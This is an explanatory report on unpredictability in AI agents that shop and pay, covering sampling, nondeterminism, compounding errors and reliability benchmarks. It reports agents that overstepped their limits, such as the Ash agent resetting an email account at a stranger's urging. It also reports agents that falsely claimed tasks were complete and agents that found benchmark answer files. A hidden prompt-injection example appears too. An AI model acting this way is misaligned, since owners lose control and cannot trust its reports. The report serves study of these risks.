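# Unpredictable behaviour in AI agents, and the case for continuing safety research on platforms where agents handle money

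## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to call its behaviour unpredictable?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task by taking actions instead of only writing answers. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action, until the task ends or someone stops it. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of planning a wedding. An agent can research venues and vendors, compare their prices and draw up the budget while the couple does something else, whereas a chatbot would answer their questions about venues.

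In autumn 2026 agents that can shop became mass consumer products. Meta released one called Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI followed later that month with Dots. Both browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, a quarter of them use it daily, and shopping is their most common use. Dots began as a feature for people paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened it to $20 subscribers and to Europe on 2 December.

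People who build and study agents often call them unpredictable. The word can mean at least four things, which need different tests and precautions. It helps to see one example of how an agent works before distinguishing them.

### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a user types: "Order another bag of the coffee I like, under $25."

The model receives that sentence as part of a much longer text, put together by the scaffold (engineers also say "harness"), a layer of ordinary software around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and resumes interrupted work. For the coffee order, the text contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, notes from earlier sessions and, near the end, the user's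 request. All of it has to fit in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at one time. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to go on.

The request does not name the coffee, so the agent has to get that detail from stored memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in detail. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files, with a long-term file, a daily log and a tool for searching both. Other files hold the agent's operating instructions and a profile of the user, and the scaffold inserts those into the context on every turn. The agent can rewrite any of these files, including its own instructions. Commercial products let users see less of what is stored. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* explains that a Dot's owner can ask it not to use some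 piece of information but cannot delete individual memories without deleting the whole Dot, so a wrong note about the coffee could be hard to remove.

The model has the name of the coffee in its context and writes a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, in this case a web search. The model only produces text, so the scaffold reads the request, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then writes more calls to open a product page, open another shop's page and put one bag in a basket. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the user's request to the finish, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions taken.

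An AI agent acts through a platform, the service that connects it to tools, accounts and funds and sets the rules for using them. On Meta's platform, a separate system called Sentinel controls the Muse agent's access to the internet and connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

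The agent must then pay. If it is a Dot, it can use ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes the steps. The user, who has already added a card, sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the payment with a face scan or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the real card is charged. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised. The shop's fraud filter may still refuse the order, since many shops tuned their defences to keep automated buyers out. If the order goes through, the text of the confirmation page is added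 to the model's context, and the model writes that the coffee is on its way.

A change anywhere along this chain can change the result. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes four layers that together shape an agent's behaviour: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. A well-trained model can still do harm if its harness is badly configured or one of its tools has too many permissions. The same model with a different memory file or payment tool is, for practical purposes, a different agent, so certifying the model alone as predictable is not enough.

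### Four senses of "unpredictable"

In the simplest sense, an agent's behaviour is unpredictable when the outcome differs between runs even though the agent, the instruction, the shop and the prices stay the same. For example, an agent might pay a $60 monthly bill correctly nine times, then on the tenth run pay the $720 yearly total printed beside it. Variation is harmless if two runs pick two equally good coffees. It becomes a problem when some of the outcomes are unacceptable, because a successful trial is then little evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

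An agent can also be sensitive to conditions, so that a small change in wording, layout or data format changes the result. *An agent pays on time when the biller writes "3 April" and a month early when the biller writes "03/04".* This agent might give the same answer every time a test is repeated, so testers would find the problem only if they thought to vary the date format.

An unforeseen course of action, in which the agent pursues its goal by a route its designers never considered, is harder to test for. *A user's card fails, and an agent told to keep a subscription from lapsing sells some of the user's shares to fund the payment.* Shapira and colleagues recorded a real case, which did not involve money, during two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. One researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, and later pressed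 it to delete the related email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives, proposed resetting the entire email account, and asked for confirmation. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner and had no authority over the account, approved the reset, and Ash cut itself off from its owner's mail system.

That study shows that such things happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often. The researchers were trying to break the agents, the agents had unrestricted control of their machines against OpenClaw's security advice, and the models are now at least ten months old. Still, nobody setting up an email assistant would have thought to forbid it from destroying the mailbox to protect a stranger's secret, and rules written in advance always miss behaviour that nobody anticipated.

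The last sense is failure without any signal of doubt. *An agent reports that the rent is paid when the bank has rejected the transfer.* In several of their cases, Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting a task as complete when the state of the computer contradicted the report. One agent announced that it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. They place their agents at level two on Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from zero to five. An agent at level two can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, but it lacks the level-three ability to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. That ability matters a good deal for payments. If an agent is wrong one time in fifty but flags the doubtful cases, its user has a short list to check. Without those flags, the user has to check all fifty results or none.

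One incident can involve more than one of these. The agent might sell the shares in only one run out of thirty, and only when the card error has a particular wording, then send a cheerful message that the subscription is safe.

### Ordinary errors and attacks

Many agent mistakes are predictable. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop. They eventually restricted it to unread messages. An agent that paid the same invoice every morning would be making the same kind of mistake, which is common in conventional software. The mistake would be expensive, but a short trial would expose it and a simple rule would fix it.

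Manipulation differs in another way, because somebody else chooses the outcome. Sopnendu Mohanty, a former chief fintech officer at Singapore's financial regulator, listed it alongside ordinary errors when he asked, in The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?*, whether agents might misunderstand a request, pick the wrong item, order twice or be influenced by a website. A buyer who receives two bags of coffee cannot tell from the delivery alone which of these happened. A platform needs to know, because better testing may prevent duplicate orders but will not stop dishonest shops from trying to manipulate agents.

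The best-known form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent will read, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the company's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text in the same context window. Training can teach a model to give the page less authority than the user, but the format contains no hard barrier between them. For example, a coffee seller could add a line to a product page saying that assistants must include the premium gift box with every order, and hide it from people by using white text on a white background. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers an earlier version of the model behind Muse, acknowledges that this earlier version, like many of its peers, is susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent.

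An attacker can reliably predict what a good prompt injection will do, and only the user is surprised. In practice, manipulation and unpredictable behaviour can be hard to separate. The stranger who kept pressing the agent Ash was manipulating it, but Ash came up with the idea of resetting the account. Variation between runs also makes security tests less reliable, because an injection that fails in fifty trials may work in the fifty-first.

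### Why money raises the stakes

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes advising from paying because a trading signal can be wrong without any assets moving, while a payment instruction or a wallet signature changes who owns what and who owes what. How much harm a mistaken payment does depends on whether anyone can undo it. Card networks have procedures for disputes and for chargebacks, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. Public blockchains generally have no equivalent, and once the network confirms a transfer, the sender depends on the recipient being willing to return the money.

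Speed is a separate problem, because an agent can work around the clock and place orders faster than anyone can read them. Approval screens slow it down to human pace, but they do little to catch a wrong total if people approve by reflex, which Meta's executives told Axios may happen when people must approve every small action.

Handling money also gives other people a reason to exploit an agent's mistakes. Nobody gains when an agent files a photograph in the wrong folder, but the recipient gains if it overpays, and the trader on the other side gains if it places a bad order. Some of these people will benefit by luck. Others will look for the conditions that cause an agent's errors and recreate them, so a fault that is rare in ordinary use may become more common.

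By contrast, an agent ordering coffee under a $25 cap can lose only about $25. Much current product design relies on limiting losses this way. In a company post quoted in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, Meta concedes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and it expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. How well a cap limits losses depends on how the agent gets access to the money.

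### How agents reach money at the end of 2026

- Shared logins. The user hands over a password and the agent signs in as the user would. Dots can already sign in to websites with passwords saved in services such as 1Password, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). For bank accounts this is the route that worries regulators most. In November the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers against giving agents their banking credentials, and some banks block agents altogether.
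- Virtual cards and tokens. Stripe, the payments company that serves Muse, issues a single-use card limited to the approved purchase wherever a shop does not accept its own Link wallet. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* lists amount, currency and merchant among the possible restrictions.
- Brokerage connections, through which an agent can place orders for shares; the American broker Robinhood offers accounts for agents. A link to a financial account does not always carry that power. The one that OpenAI launched in May for bank, card and investment accounts builds a dashboard of spending and portfolio performance, as Miami Herald's *ChatGPT adds financial tools to help you integrate accounts* (2026) describes it.
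- Cryptocurrency wallets. Coinbase, an American exchange, launched wallets in February from which agents can hold funds, send payments and trade without human approval at each step, according to *AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared* (2026), a guide on the website of the card company Privacy.com. Coinbase also documents x402, a method by which software pays for data or services over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar.
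- Personal agents that can buy. Muse, Dots and their rivals Grok Bot and Instinct package one or more of these routes for people who would never set up a wallet for a piece of software. Muse's 10 million users are the best available measure of the scale. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users is for ChatGPT as a whole, including everyone who has never created a Dot.

For now, a person approves each purchase that Muse makes through Stripe's Link or a Dot makes through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval, and OpenAI expects users eventually to approve whole categories or periods of spending in advance, as The Paypers reports. When OpenAI widened access to Dots in December, it announced that they had become less likely to ask for permission already given, while still checking before important actions,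 in a post quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). The agent therefore partly judges for itself which actions are important, and that judgement can vary like any other.

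## Why does the same agent act differently on the same task?

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A program called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on variation in agents. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next one. The variety can be useful in a chatbot, where it mostly changes the wording, but some of an agent's tokens spell out the name of a tool, a payee or an amount, so a different draw can change what the agent does.

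A setting called temperature controls how far the decoder favours the highest scores. If s(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Consider again the agent that usually pays a $60 monthly bill and sometimes pays the $720 yearly total printed beside it. Suppose that when the model comes to write the amount, "60" scores 2.2 points more than "720" and nothing else comes close. At a temperature of 1 the agent writes 60 about 90% of the time, and at 0.5 about 98.8% of the time. At zero the decoder always takes the top score, so the agent ought to behave identically on every run.

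### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

A model can give different outputs for the same input even when it is set to always choose the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model chooses.

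The order of addition changes because a server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the chip splits up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. An agent's choice of payee can therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the server is. Engineers commonly blamed parallel processing, on the theory that the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. But when Thinking Machines Lab ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, it got exactly the same answer every time.

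To see how much this matters, the lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote parts of the software so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test job that normally took 26.

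The makers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this fix the same month, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The fix has not become universal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still finds that a prompt can produce different text at temperature zero depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch. The effects can be large for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, when only the hardware and batch size changed.

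Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 coding tasks, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the normal setting, for 60,000 runs. Scores varied about as much at zero as at the normal setting. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature but only 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 did equally well at both.

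Even a deterministic server would guarantee the same output only for the same input, and a deployed agent rarely gets the same input twice. Between runs, a price may change, the memory file may gain a line, or a website may time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that holding the decoder's random numbers fixed does not prevent any of these changes.

### From one token to a different course of action

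Most differences between runs start small. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text. The agent then reads its own earlier output along with the results of its actions, so the difference affects everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund request, which might ask the customer a question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a human in a third. Each action returns different text, so by the next step the agent is working on a slightly different problem in each run.

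The more decisions a task requires, the more chances there are for two runs to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found that scores varied most between runs on complex tasks spanning several applications, and least on simple operations within a single application.

### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks are a concern because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing a 50-step task. To complete the task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

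Real agents break both assumptions. Errors share causes, so they occur together. An agent that misreads a currency at step 3 will get every later conversion wrong, while an agent that reads it correctly may get them all right. Agents can also recover from errors. If a bank rejects a malformed account number, the agent can read the rejection and look the number up again. If the agent catches and repairs four errors in five, the effective reliability per step rises to 99.8% and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises to about 90%. But agents can also spoil correct work. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,758 coding runs and found five in which the agent wrote exactly the reference solution and later destroyed it. A saved copy rescued all five. Such cases were very rare, but overwriting or endlessly reworking correct code was the most common pattern among failures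 where the agent had been editing the right functions.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding idea to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by how long a human would need to do it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

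Zhao argues that the usual data cannot show this either. If half of all tasks are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 95%, the average failure rate at the first step is about 2.6%. By step 51 most runs on hard tasks have already failed, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones and their average failure rate is about 0.5%. The rate seems to fall fivefold although no task became safer. Repeating the same task helps to distinguish a real fall in risk from a change in the mix of tasks. Zhao's estimates from repeated runs suggest that risk may even rise during a task for five leading models in an older data set from METR, an independent evaluator. These estimates depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in METR's newer data the result depends on how human times were obtained.

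In the same METR data, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, a finding Zhao takes from earlier work by Nguyen and Fithian. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Many failures are therefore due to the task rather than chance, and trying again will not help with those.

### Drift away from the usual tools

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) investigated why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails it. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 practical tasks three times each, in software such as Gmail, Notion and online shops. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Lee compared the successful and failed runs within each of these pairs to hold the model and the task constant.

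To score a run, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs by other model families used on the same task. The score is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the list, divided by the number that appear in either, so a run loses points for skipping a usual tool or adding an unusual one. On a scale from 0 to 1, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones. Lee estimates that a gap of this size goes with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The tendency is modest, and in about 40% of the pairings the successful runs scored no higher than the failed ones.

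The result about sequences is stronger. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a base of 18.1%. In one task, creating a project milestone from a data file, the successful and the failed run made the same first five calls. On the sixth call, the failed run fetched a web page when it should have written the file. It then made 32 more unusual calls and stopped without writing the file.

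Good and bad runs had similar scores for the first half of the task, and the gap became clear only near the end. This is compatible with the finding that runs diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, because two runs can phrase their plans differently from the first line and still call the same tools for a long time. Lee's score also doesn't measure the instructions an agent gives each tool, so an agent that pays $720 through the correct payment tool gets full marks.

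Lee claims that drifting from the usual path causes runs to fail. This assumes that the randomness in a run is not systematically related to its chance of success. Lee supports the assumption by showing that the first tool an agent chose did not predict how the run ended. But randomness affects more than the choice of tools. It could lead the model to misread a file, for example, which may cause the run both to drift and to fail, and steering the run back would not correct the misreading. Lee accepts that the data cannot rule out a hidden common cause of this kind. Failure could also cause drift, because an agent whose task has already gone wrong has reason to try unusual tools. That would fit a gap between successful and failed runs that opens late. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs that had drifted furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9%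 to 53.7%, but this estimate comes from a statistical model, and Lee leaves the experiment to later work.

### Separating variation from repeated mistakes

An expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* shows two ways of being unreliable. The model Doubao scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. Qwen's best run scored 0.80, as good as Claude Opus's best, but Qwen couldn't repeat it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put numbers on this difference with a formula from statistics:

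Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the agent's average result is from the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as total variance across a set of questions divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the agent repeats the same errors every time, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

If we measure error on the $60 bill as the average squared difference from the right amount, an agent that pays $720 every time has an error of 660², or 435,600. All of it is bias, so the agent's error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0. An agent that pays $60 nine times and $720 once pays $126 on average. Its squared bias is 66², or 4,356, and its variance is 39,204. Its total error is therefore 43,560, and its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second agent has a higher error-incoherence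 even though its total error is a tenth of the first agent's, because the measure doesn't reflect the size of the error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They scored multiple-choice questions with a version of the formula that compares probabilities. For coding tasks, they recorded which automated checks each attempt passed.

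Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. Giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning made its errors slightly less incoherent, except for Sonnet 4.

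Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but equally or slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure step by step, and the larger models' errors were more incoherent.

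The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a user posting as RobertM argues that the term "incoherent" misleads readers because it would apply strongly to a nearly perfect model whose few errors were scattered, but not to a broken model that always gives the same answer. RobertM also reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stays the same or improves as models get larger. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, disputed that reading but agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of length as their most robust finding.

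*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the claim that longer reasoning makes answers vary more. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Length and variation would still be correlated, so a platform could use length to decide which runs get an extra check. But a platform that hoped to make its agents steadier by shortening their reasoning would be relying on length to cause the variation, which is much less certain.

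Another objection is that scatter has several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between agents that lose track of something they read earlier, agents that never check, and agents that understand the situation but choose badly. The paper predicts that lost context accounts for most of the scatter, but offers no data. It proposes testing this by repeating the key information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. Memory loss did play a part in the Lobstar Wilde case, discussed later, which involved real money.

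The experiments all used models from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the models people use now. The closest recent evidence is *Latent Coherence* (October 2026), which tests whether newer models' probability estimates are consistent with each other. For example, a model's direct estimate of the chance that a payment will arrive late should match the chance implied by its answers about each possible cause. The split between noise and persistent error varied considerably between models. GLM's inconsistency was mostly noise, while 44% of DeepSeek's was persistent, the largest share of any model tested. These results cover estimates rather than actions, so they are weak evidence of how an agent's mistakes would divide between noise and persistent error over a long task.

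### What a platform can do about each

Combining answers from repeated runs reduces variation but doesn't correct a mistake that every run makes. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by averaging o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias did not change. For amounts of money, a vote makes more sense than an average, since the average of the ten bill payments is $126, which nobody owes. If each run independently has a one in ten chance of choosing $720, the majority of three runs will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. But if the agent reads "03/04" as the wrong month on every run, all three runs will agree on the wrong date, and their agreement will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

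Voting also has to happen before any money moves. Hägele and colleagues warn that combining several attempts is impractical for agents that act in the world, because nobody can usually reset the world between attempts. A coding agent can go back to a saved copy of its work, as Kim and colleagues' agents could, but an agent that repeats a payment sends the money twice. A platform can still have the agent prepare the same payment several times without sending it, compare the payee, amount and date, and ask the user when they differ. This takes several times as much computing, and it works only if preparing the payment has no outside effects, such as an email to the supplier.

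Preventing repeated mistakes requires fixing their cause, which might mean using a clearer date format, making a tool reject the yearly total when the user asked for the monthly bill, or training the model further. Repeated mistakes may also be the larger problem on difficult work. In the Toolathlon data, about 85% of failed runs came from model-task pairs where the model failed all three times, although some of those models may have failed in a different way each time.

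A platform can often tell which kind of fault it has by replaying the case. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the full text the model received and every result its tools returned, so that engineers can rerun the case without touching a live account. If the agent chooses $720 in all thirty replays, they should look for something in the instructions, the bill or the model that leads it there. If it does so in only three, comparing several prepared payments before sending one would catch most of the errors.

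## How consistent and reliable are current agents when measured?

A replay helps engineers understand one fault, but a platform choosing between agents, or deciding whether one may pay bills without asking, needs to know how an agent performs across many tasks and many attempts. Developers usually publish only the share of tasks their agent completed, often after trying each task just once. Readers cannot tell from that figure whether the agent always fails on the same few tasks or might fail on any of them.

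The most thorough attempt to measure the difference is Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on twelve measures and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Whether that conclusion is right depends a good deal on how the measures work.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

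Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent with an 80% success rate has about a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) and about a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version passes the tests should care about pass@5. Someone whose agent pays the rent every month needs every payment to be correct, and at 80% per run, the chance of twelve correct payments in a row is about 7%.

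Real results don't follow these formulas exactly, because tasks differ in difficulty. τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k in 2024. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites the τ-bench result for GPT-4o, which succeeded in 60% of single runs but succeeded eight times out of eight only 25% of the time. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the figure for eight runs would have been 1.7%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Testers therefore can't calculate pass^k from an average success rate and have to run each task repeatedly.

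### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four concerns that recur across those fields: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measured each with scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

Consistency means behaving the same way when conditions are the same. To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times, takes the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculates

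(2p − 1)²,

then averages the result over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1. So do five failures, because the measure is meant to capture repeatability separately from skill. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. Now take two agents that both succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks. If one always solves the same 80 tasks, its outcome consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, it scores 0.36. The first agent's owner can find the 20 bad tasks and keep the agent away from them.

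The formula has been corrected since the paper's first draft, which gave any task with a mixed result a zero, so four successes in five scored the same as three. The Princeton group's public dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, credits four readers with spotting the mistake. The correction did not change the overall finding. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' own account of the draft, had already described the gains as modest. The corrected score still overstates agents' consistency when there are few runs, because a few results often match by chance. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs, though its true consistency is zero.

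Two further measures compare trajectories, the sequences of actions an agent takes, across runs. The first measures whether the agent used the same kinds of action in similar proportions, and the second whether it used them in the same order. Suppose a shopping agent searches twice, compares prices and pays, and on its next run searches, compares, searches again and pays. It scores 1 for the mix of actions, which is identical, but 0.5 for order, because two of the four positions have changed. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that the comparison covers only successful runs, because failed ones can differ for unrelated reasons. A last measure, resource consistency, falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more from run to run.

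Robustness is an agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness separately for rephrased instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. Calibration measures whether tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its tasks and says "70%" after every one is perfectly calibrated, but it discriminates no better than chance, so its user can't tell which 30% to check. The overall predictability score combines calibration and discrimination. It is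 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure). After a rating of 90%, the squared gap is 0.81 for a failure and 0.01 for a success.

Safety has a narrow meaning in the paper: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm follows. A language model acting as judge reads the record of each run, looks for violations, and grades them low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The score is

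Safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations).

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high score. They treat any fall in safety as a problem, whatever the other scores.

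That is a sensible precaution, but the safety score is an average. Over 100 runs, an agent that commits one grave violation gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits four trivial ones. The operators of a platform that handles money would have to read the individual violations to tell the two agents apart.

### How the Princeton group ran the tests

The 15 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The group tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and running code. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent works for an imaginary airline and talks to a simulated customer about bookings, cancellations and refunds. An attempt succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the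 right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences like those of real users. They also changed details such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and renamed the fields in the tools' output to test sensitivity to data formats.

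Faults affected 20% of tool calls. The agents handled them very well, but the test may have been too easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An error would then reach the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and most runs with ten calls would contain no error at all. High scores for handling faults are therefore weak evidence that an agent would behave well during a real outage at a bank.

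Before publishing the final results, the group also had to stop agents from finding the answers to GAIA. Some agents went to websites that hosted copies of the test, and the correct answer was in a file that the agent could open. The researchers removed the answers and blocked the sites. They also fixed a missing component that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

### What the scores show

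On the dashboard's main leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability, and an agent that solves 74.6% of tasks ranks above it.

Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the bottom agent and the top one, rising from 0.43 to 0.84. Consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82, and robustness barely differs, at 0.92 and 0.94.

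This qualifies the headline finding in two ways. Robustness was close to its maximum even for the weakest model, so a third of the index had almost no room to improve, which was bound to make the rise in reliability look small beside the steep rise in accuracy. But part of the gain in predictability came from higher accuracy, and without it reliability would have risen even less. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so its score rises whenever it solves more tasks, even if it is no better at judging its own limits.

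The table illustrates this with scores for one early model and two recent ones, taken from the τ-bench pages of Princeton's dashboard: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
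| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
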